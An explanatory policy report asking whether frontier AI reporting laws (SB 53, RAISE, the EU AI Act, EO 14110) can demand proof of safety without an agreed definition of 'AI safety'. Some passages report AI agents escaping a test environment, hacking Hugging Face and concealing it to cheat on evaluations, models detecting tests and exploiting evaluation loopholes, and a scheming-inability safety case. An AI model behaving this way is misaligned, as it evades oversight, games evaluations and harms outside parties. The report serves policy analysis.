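# Can a frontier AI reporting law demand proof of safety when "AI safety" and "responsible AI" have no agreed definition?

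## The argument and the background it needs

Frontier AI reporting laws require developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to tell a government or the public about the models' risks, the tests the developers ran and incidents after release. The duties in such a law form a reporting regime. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws, and the United States had a federal reporting duty from October 2023 to January 2025.

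Some policymakers want more than reports. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of a process under which the riskiest new models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the executive order that followed in June expanded voluntary oversight but did not introduce licensing. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release.

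Both ideas assume that a developer can prove a model safe and that an official can check the proof. A common objection is that they can't, because neither "AI safety" nor the looser phrase "responsible AI" has a settled meaning, and nobody can prove a property whose meaning is unsettled. Can a reporting law still demand proof of safety?

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the objection runs:

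1. Proving that a model is safe requires a criterion of safety.
2. No agreed criterion exists, because "AI safety" and "responsible AI" have no agreed meaning.
3. A regulator without a criterion cannot tell a true safety claim from a false one.
4. Therefore a reporting regime cannot demand proof of safety.

In this report, a criterion is a test with a stated measure and pass mark. Different assessors who apply it to the same evidence should reach the same result. A definition gives the meaning of a term but need not include a way to test for it. For example, "Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk" is a definition, while "The model gives usable help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts at a listed set of dangerous requests" is close to a criterion, whether or not that threshold is the right one. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a stated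 risk at or below a stated level.

The inference in premise 2 from a missing definition to a missing criterion is shaky. A legislature could set a pass mark for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, without defining "safety". It could also adopt a good definition and still have no test. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also has a gap, because it assumes that a law should not demand what the regulator cannot check at the time. A law can require a signed statement now and punish a false one years later, when an accident or a whistleblower exposes it.

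Premise 2 still has serious support. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) looked at the EU's AI Act, China's rules and the main US framework, which is voluntary. They concluded that no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets that standard. They also doubt that standard test scores can fill the gap, citing an experiment in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after trivial changes to the prompt's format.

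*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint's provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. Two of its central dangers, loss of control over AI and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), have no accepted measurement. Khan writes that a duty to monitor such dangers "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists".

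Neither work draws the conclusion in step 4. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure, which a statistical test could then check. Khan thinks transparency duties are the part of the blueprint that a government could set up soonest, because templates already exist. So two of the clearest current statements of premise 2 come from people who think lawmakers can fill the gap, or can usefully act before they do.

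### Two ambiguities

The argument sounds stronger than it is because two of its terms can each mean different things.

"Agreed" may mean accepted by everyone or fixed by the lawmaker. Drivers, engineers and residents will never agree on the safe speed for a given street, but the legislature sets a limit anyway, and a police officer with a radar gun can then prove that a driver broke it. If "agreed" means accepted by everyone, premise 2 is very probably true but gives the argument little support, because nothing in the argument shows that proof requires universal acceptance. If it means fixed by the lawmaker, premise 2 is a claim about what statutes and regulations contain, and reading them will show whether it is true.

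"Demand proof" can mean at least three things. A law may require information, such as test results and incident reports. It may require reasons, as in OpenAI's blueprint, which would have developers explain why the risks that remain after safeguards "are appropriately managed". Or it may require a demonstration that passes a test, which Hassett's phrase and Sexton's vetting seem to call for.

The four steps apply mainly to the demonstration. To check whether a company handed over its test results, an official doesn't need a view on whether the model is safe. Reasons are harder to assess. A reviewer with no pass mark can still spot an argument that ignores contrary evidence or relies on a test nobody ran, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a decent argument is good enough.

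### Frontier models and the evidence about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer questions in biology and draft contracts. The category changes as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary now. Lawmakers therefore need a marker that officials can apply, and they usually choose the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the EU's safety duties begin at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or ten trillion trillion. Computing power is a poor direct measure of danger, but it is attractive as a marker because a company can count it and can estimate it before training ends.

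Few companies train models on this scale. Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known.

Knowledge of a model's dangers comes largely from evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions. In red-teaming, testers attack the model as a hostile user would. In uplift trials, they measure how much a model helps people with a task. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices to study the risk of biological weapons, tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

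A poor score is weak evidence of safety because a more determined user may get more out of the model than the tester did. More recently, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Developers set out what they will do with such results in a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and manages severe risks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools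 available in 2021. It then needs stronger safeguards before release.

A capability threshold is a substitute for a risk threshold, which is the level of likelihood and severity of harm above which a risk is unacceptable. The substitution is understandable, since testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how often somebody will do harm with it. But OpenAI's threshold uses the word "meaningful" without putting a number on it, and the company's own staff judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

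The developer also holds most of the evidence. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that a company could report the design, data and objectives of ongoing training runs, the results of internal tests, near misses, and failures of its own procedures. Outsiders can try a model only after the company releases it, and they do not see the tests the company keeps private. Governments' lack of information has left gaps in draft laws before. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address the broad models underlying today's chatbots at all.

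The US government does have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five developers before release, according to CSIS. But Khan judges that the government lacks the model access, methods and specialist staff to evaluate frontier models alone. This obstacle is separate from the one in premise 3, because even a regulator with a perfect criterion could not verify a safety claim without evidence. Reporting duties directly address the lack of evidence.

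### From voluntary commitments to binding law

Governments began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of them at the White House (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archived copy of the announcement). The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), opens with a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them. It then explains the duty as a list of activities: test the systems, let outsiders test them, assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, and publish the results. A company could do all of that and still release a dangerous model. The text also describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which suggests that its drafters knew they could not say what test result would count as safe.

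The next round came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed up, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The two host governments announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that each signatory would publish a safety framework. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the 2023 promises in one respect: each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. The text defines "frontier AI" but not "safety". It also requires that outsiders or the company itself be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which calls for something like a criterion. The companies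 choose that criterion, with input from governments "as appropriate".

Between those two rounds came the first binding duty in the United States. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), lists the contents of those reports:

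- training activities, under way or planned, and the security measures protecting them
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how the company guards them
- the results of red-team tests, with a description of measures taken "to meet safety objectives"

Until the government wrote its guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report whatever tests they had run on a few named dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

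"Serious risk" is a vague basis for a legal duty, so until the Secretary issued technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

The order contains 33 lettered definitions, including "AI red-teaming", "watermarking" and "omics". The list omits "safety" and "responsible AI", although the order's first paragraph uses the phrase "responsible AI". The order also required companies to describe their efforts to meet "safety objectives" but did not specify those objectives.

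None of this prevented the government from collecting information. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require quarterly notifications and give companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Officials could return an incomplete answer and require a new one within 14 days, but they had no test for rejecting a complete and truthful answer because the model was too dangerous. In the terms used above, the department was demanding information, which required a list of questions more than a theory of safety.

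President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with many other measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order was in force too briefly to produce much evidence on how well the reports worked, and its revocation does not show that missing definitions made them fail.

Binding law continued elsewhere with the EU's AI Act of 2024, followed by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, including a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, while more modest ones that mirror the industry's own practice became law. The laws share a core that requires developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. Much of this comes from the voluntary period, and California kept the Seoul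 arrangement under which each developer defines its own thresholds.

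## What "AI safety" and "responsible AI" mean

"AI safety" and "responsible AI" have no universally accepted meaning, as premise 2 says. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, report no clear consensus, in practice or in academia, on what makes an AI system safe. A US National Science Foundation workshop reached a similar conclusion in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). But people disagree about what a term means for different reasons, and lawmakers can address some of them.

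### Four meanings of "AI safety"

In its widest use, "AI safety" means preventing any harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend this use as "the Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes harms from biased hiring software and lost privacy as well as from engineered viruses. The British government has used the term about as broadly, to mean preventing and mitigating harms "whether accidental or deliberate", according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

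A narrower use of "AI safety" covers only catastrophes, mostly from systems more advanced than today's. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Catastrophic Conception and find it in the way many people in the field describe themselves. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical researchers, the site exists mainly because powerful AIs with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced.

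Engineers defined "safety" long before AI companies needed a definition. Fearnley and Habli describe the dominant engineering definition, in which a system is safe when it is free of unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Standards for industrial electronics and for cars use this definition. Some researchers treat AI safety as just a branch of safety engineering, a view Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Engineering Conception.

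In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns engineers not to confuse safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For example, the makers of a self-driving car want it to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can do what its makers intended and still break that requirement. The requirement is also testable, because it specifies what to measure and what counts as a pass.

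In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose reserving "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for resistance to deliberate attack. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so defending against attackers requires cryptography with a secret key. Khlaaf instead distinguishes the terms by the direction of harm, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security protecting the system from its surroundings.

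The two dividing lines lead to different classifications of a danger that governments have named since the White House commitments of 2023. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon, Lin and colleagues would have to call it a security failure because somebody attacked the model on purpose, while under Khlaaf's definition it is a safety failure because the harm falls on the outside world.

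Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, yet do not apply it. They distinguish between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they sort cases. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that, in practice, people in the field often treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal.

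Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for making the Safety Conception operative because they think a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help reduce harm. They argue that defining the field by catastrophe fails to explain this, since most technical work uses existing models and applies to large and small harms alike. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Defining the field as engineering also fails, because it leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. Any definition narrower than the Safety Conception would also exclude some useful projects and experts before anyone had compared their merits. Some readers may worry that work on catastrophes would lose out under the broader definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply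 that it would keep its priority wherever its merits justified it.

The explanatory half of this argument is convincing. The practical half assumes that researchers can weigh preventing a rare disaster against reducing common, smaller harms, but people who disagree about the odds of the disaster will weigh them differently. The bigger limitation for a reporting law is that the Safety Conception classifies research projects, so a legislature that adopted it word for word would know which experts to consult but not which models are safe.

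Published research only partly supports the criticism that the AI safety field uses a narrower concept of safety than it claims to. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work and found that it covered a wide range of risks, not mostly existential ones. They suggest that later reviews include preprints and online forums, where writing on catastrophic risks is probably more common.

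*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keyword lists and a language model filter to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. But the keyword lists determine who belongs to each group, and about half of the authors with two or more papers matched both lists, so the division is real but the groups are less separate than the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

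### "Responsible AI"

"Responsible AI" is even vaguer. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers from 2020 and 2021 and narrowed 10,313 results to 254. Only five explicitly offered elements of a definition. All five listed fairness, accountability and transparency, and two listed safety. Göllner and colleagues also found that authors often used "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI".

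The search behind the figure of five may have missed papers that define responsible AI without mentioning privacy. It required the word "privacy" together with a word beginning "ethic", "explain" or "trust", and did not include "responsible".

In *Responsible AI*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched more widely, checking the titles and keywords of AI articles published since 2015 for any of fourteen terms, including "fair", "safety" and "privacy". They analysed 17,799 articles from two large indexes, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 380 formed the core group that used the phrase "responsible AI" itself. This paper too reports no consensus on the phrase's definition.

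Scholars also disagree about which term includes the other. Zhang and colleagues list safety as one of thirteen principles of responsible AI, while *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) treats responsible AI as one part of AI safety.

Ordinary usage explains some of the difference between "safe" and "responsible". People and organisations can be responsible because they can know what they are doing, choose otherwise and answer for the result. A bridge can be safe, but it can't be responsible in that sense. According to Zhang and colleagues, industry treats responsible AI as a way of designing, developing and deploying systems within a legal and ethical framework. This describes how a company behaves, and the evidence for it consists largely of records of who reviewed the model, which tests they ran and whether anyone acted on the results. Evidence of safety has to concern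 what the system does, or could do, to people.

A company's carefulness and its model's safety are different things, because a careful company may release a model with a danger nobody foresaw and a careless one may release a safe model by luck. The White House commitments' list of activities blurred this difference. Usage varies, though. Göllner and colleagues' own definition mostly concerns a system's decisions, which should be fair, explainable to users and protective of their privacy.

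### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a question about safety makes sense only once a context has been specified, although developers and governments usually describe models themselves as safe or dangerous. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email, because the malicious content is on the web page it lures the reader to, which the model never sees. Developers could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern general biology, and a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

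In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety emerges from a whole system, not from any single component. Singhal infers that developers' safety frameworks provide something closer to security, because they keep a model within a boundary the developer drew without showing that society would tolerate the remaining risk. Khlaaf adds that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk unless someone describes the conditions in which it will operate.

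Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse to generate any nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile, but a refusal to write any emails would be hard to justify.

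O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. One could accept this point about remedies and still hold that safety is a property of the whole system. A stronger reply builds on the concession about nude images. Where refusing a whole class of requests would do little harm to honest users, a requirement on the model alone can lower the risk in nearly every setting. Assessors can also compare two models by holding the setting fixed, much as crash tests compare cars without predicting where anyone will drive.

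Even *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which criticizes model-level thinking from the perspective of safety engineering, recommends stating safety goals for the broader system and then translating them into requirements on the model. So Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that safety is a property of the broader system, but O'Keefe also seems right that one may act on it through the model. A law can set requirements for a model if it also specifies the setting they assume.

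### Four cases

Suppose a model refuses every question about weapons but ranks job applicants unfairly. If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, the ranking doesn't count against the model's safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider preventing such unfairness part of AI safety, and Lin and colleagues' definition also covers unintended harm to individuals. A traditional safety engineer would probably disagree with both, because an unfair ranking does not damage health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli treat the inclusion of discrimination as "concept creep", the gradual widening of a word connected with harm. They say the same of existential risk, so the catastrophic meaning also departs from traditional usage. The model fails as responsible AI on all five lists that Göllner and colleagues found, because each includes fairness.

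A model may behave well behind its developer's interface, but once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can strip out its refusals. Although the weights are the same in both settings, these are two different systems, and one of them is unsafe. This is puzzling only if safety is a property of the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one difference between the settings, which is that a company hosting its model can monitor queries and suspend accounts.

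They would also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The judgement about software flaws is now too old to rely on. Whatever the current risks, a claim that a model is safe is incomplete unless the developer says how the model is released.

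An agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, could escape its test environment without injuring anyone. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. Rough recounts that agents from an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for data that would help them cheat on evaluations.

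Safety engineers, as Khlaaf explains, look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and assess how likely and how severe the harm would be. An escaped agent therefore counts against safety even if it causes no harm. People worried about catastrophe would see the escape as a warning about more capable agents. In computer security, according to Singhal, a system is breached as soon as it enters a forbidden state. The definitions all count the escape as a safety failure, but they would lead investigators to examine different things. Domino and Weedon complain that news coverage focused on a "rogue" agent, while an independent investigation detailed several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the incident.

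A model may also be harmless only because it is weak. Under the engineering definition, such a model is safe. Some people resist that conclusion, as in the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. A commenter there gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The car is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists, but using the rod without one would be foolish. A regulator likewise needs good reason to believe a system is safe, which can be missing even when the system is safe.

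It can be hard to establish that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Google DeepMind has argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not tell whether "model" meant only the language model or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it. The distinction matters because a model that is unable to scheme on its own may be able to do so with tools.

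### Which disagreements a legislature can settle

People may agree on every fact about the model in the hiring example and still disagree about which harms count. No experiment can show whether discrimination is a matter of "safety". A legislature can stipulate an answer by listing the harms its statute covers.

Governments change their lists of AI risks. Fearnley and Habli note that in 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute treated biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. Singhal reports that in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. Domino and Weedon point out that the institutions that write these lists have their own incentives. If a legislature leaves the list to developers, they will stipulate which risks count.

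People who agree on the harms may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In Singhal's summary, the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, with current social values determining what is tolerable. Fearnley and Habli likewise find no universal level of acceptable risk, and find that judgements vary by industry and application.

People who write about advanced AI define "safe" in very different ways. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts an artificial general intelligence as "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That definition comes from a discussion of how hard the technical problem is, and nobody offers it as a licensing rule, but it shows how little the word "safe" conveys on its own. A legislature can also set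 an acceptable level of risk, but this is politically harder than listing harms, because setting a number above zero means admitting that the law will tolerate some harm. The legislature would also have to turn that number into a test.

Other disagreements concern facts. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examine two camps that they call Ethics and Alignment, though they warn that both are stereotypes. They write that the quarrel arguably stems in part from disagreement about how likely AI agents that nobody can control are. The Alignment camp generally expects such agents to become possible eventually, while the Ethics camp considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values. Alignment leans towards the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics leans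 towards those who already bear most of the burdens. Agreement on the facts wouldn't resolve this difference in values, but it would probably reduce many of the disputes about urgency, money and regulation.

A statute can't settle how likely a disaster is. It can tell officials what to assume in the meantime, for example that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation may be dangerous, but that assumption may be wrong. Only research can show whether a model's refusals hold up against a determined attacker, or how much its help adds to what a novice could find elsewhere. Lawmakers can choose the baseline for judging a model's marginal risk, but someone still has to measure how much risk the model adds to that baseline.

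This weakens the causal claim in premise 2. Rough describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Much of that disagreement would remain even if every party agreed on a definition, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason a criterion is missing.

### Whether the terms are essentially contested

A sceptic could answer that stipulating a definition only hides the problem, because people will always fight over a word like "safety". The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such terms essentially contested concepts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to "artificial general intelligence", explains that competent users of such a term disagree endlessly about how to apply it. They are not confused, but the concept mixes description with approval or disapproval in a way that evidence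 cannot resolve. Such a concept is also internally complex and open to revision as new cases arise, and its rival users know that others dispute it. Gallie also required that the rivals recognise a shared exemplar, a model case from which they all start.

"Responsible AI" meets several of these conditions. Calling a system or company responsible praises it, and the long lists of principles leave plenty of room to argue about which matter most. "AI safety" fits less well, although it also expresses approval, and the widening that Fearnley and Habli describe counts as revision in response to new cases.

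But a shared exemplar of a safe AI system is hard to find, because the two camps come from different traditions. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety camp to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on superintelligence, and the ethics camp to critical theory and the social study of technology. Evidence could also resolve the part of the dispute that concerns likelihoods. And according to Fearnley and Habli, safety engineers broadly agree on what "safety" means but leave the acceptable level of risk to each industry.

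Even a perfect fit would leave a legislature free to stipulate a meaning, as it does with speed limits.

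## What reporting laws define and what they ask for

California's legislature and the EU's could each have stipulated a general meaning for "safety". Neither did. Their laws name particular harms instead, and New York and Illinois have largely followed California. The laws also ask developers to describe their practice, a demand that falls between the information and the reasons distinguished earlier. In rising order of strength, a law can require a developer to:

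1. disclose facts, such as a model's release date or its score on a test
2. describe its practice, such as how it decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards
3. justify a judgement, such as its view that the remaining risk is acceptable
4. demonstrate that a model passes a test

An official can check a company's description of its safety practices against its conduct without a threshold for what counts as safe. A law would need that threshold only if it required companies to demonstrate safety, and none of the four regimes appears to do so. The EU comes closest, because developers there commit to setting measurable limits for themselves and staying within them.

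The main terms of the laws appear below and come from three sources. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is the enacted California text. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for laboratory staff by two METR researchers. The Illinois terms come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
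|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2026 | Beginning of 2027 | Code since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers, in laws modelled on California's | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
| Harm named | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Essentially California's definition of an incident | "Systemic risk", with four listed dangers and no casualty figure |
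| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Left to the developer | Capability thresholds, tests, safeguards | Much the same, though New York wants more detail | Criteria for acceptable risk, with reasons |
| Strongest general demand | Describe practice | Describe practice | Justify a judgement |

### California's SB 53

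The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act's substitute for "safety" is "catastrophic risk". This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

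- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The act does not count information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, so it uses a version of marginal risk. The definition does not cover unfair ranking of job applicants.

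The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in California's act set how severe a harm must be. The act doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, because it puts no number on "foreseeable and material". Two assessors could agree that a misused model might kill thousands and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

The law mainly requires large developers to describe their practices. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights and managing the risks of models the company uses internally. According to the legislative analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess,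 mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

The act also requires developers to report some plain facts. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

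The act requires developers to give reasons in only a few minor cases. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and any developer that redacts part of a document must explain why. No provision requires a developer to show that a model's risk is low. As written, a company could publish an assessment that found a high risk of catastrophe and release the model the same day without breaching the act, unless its own framework ruled that out.

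The exception for a company's own framework is important because SB 53 makes the framework binding. According to the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. A company that commits to not releasing a model that scores above 60 percent on a named test of weapons knowledge gives the state a criterion to enforce, while a promise to "consider the results carefully" gives it almost nothing. The act treats both documents alike. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

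SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence. A developer does not have to prove that its model poses no catastrophic risk before saying so, but if the claim turns out to be false, it may have to show why it was reasonable to believe it. The objection overlooks this option of punishing false safety claims after the fact.

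Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as "trust but verify" in their Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. One purpose is to produce evidence for later and perhaps stricter rules.

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify who is covered, so the legislature evidently understood what a checkable criterion is and wanted one for deciding who reports. The act orders no such review of the definition of "catastrophic risk" or of the incidents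 that developers must report.

### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that all of them cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

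Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline. According to Fischer and Presta, New York and Illinois both use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, so their shorter deadline gets officials the same narrow set of reports sooner. A company that decides an event is not a "critical safety incident" under California's law will probably reach the same conclusion under the other two.

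More detailed frameworks could help, because a specific description is easier to compare with what the company does. But they would still only describe the company's practices. According to these accounts, neither state specifies what result a model must achieve before release.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition uses the word "safety" without defining it, and has no threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion.

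Article 55 of the Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice gives the details. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it is presumed to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations and can expect more requests for information.

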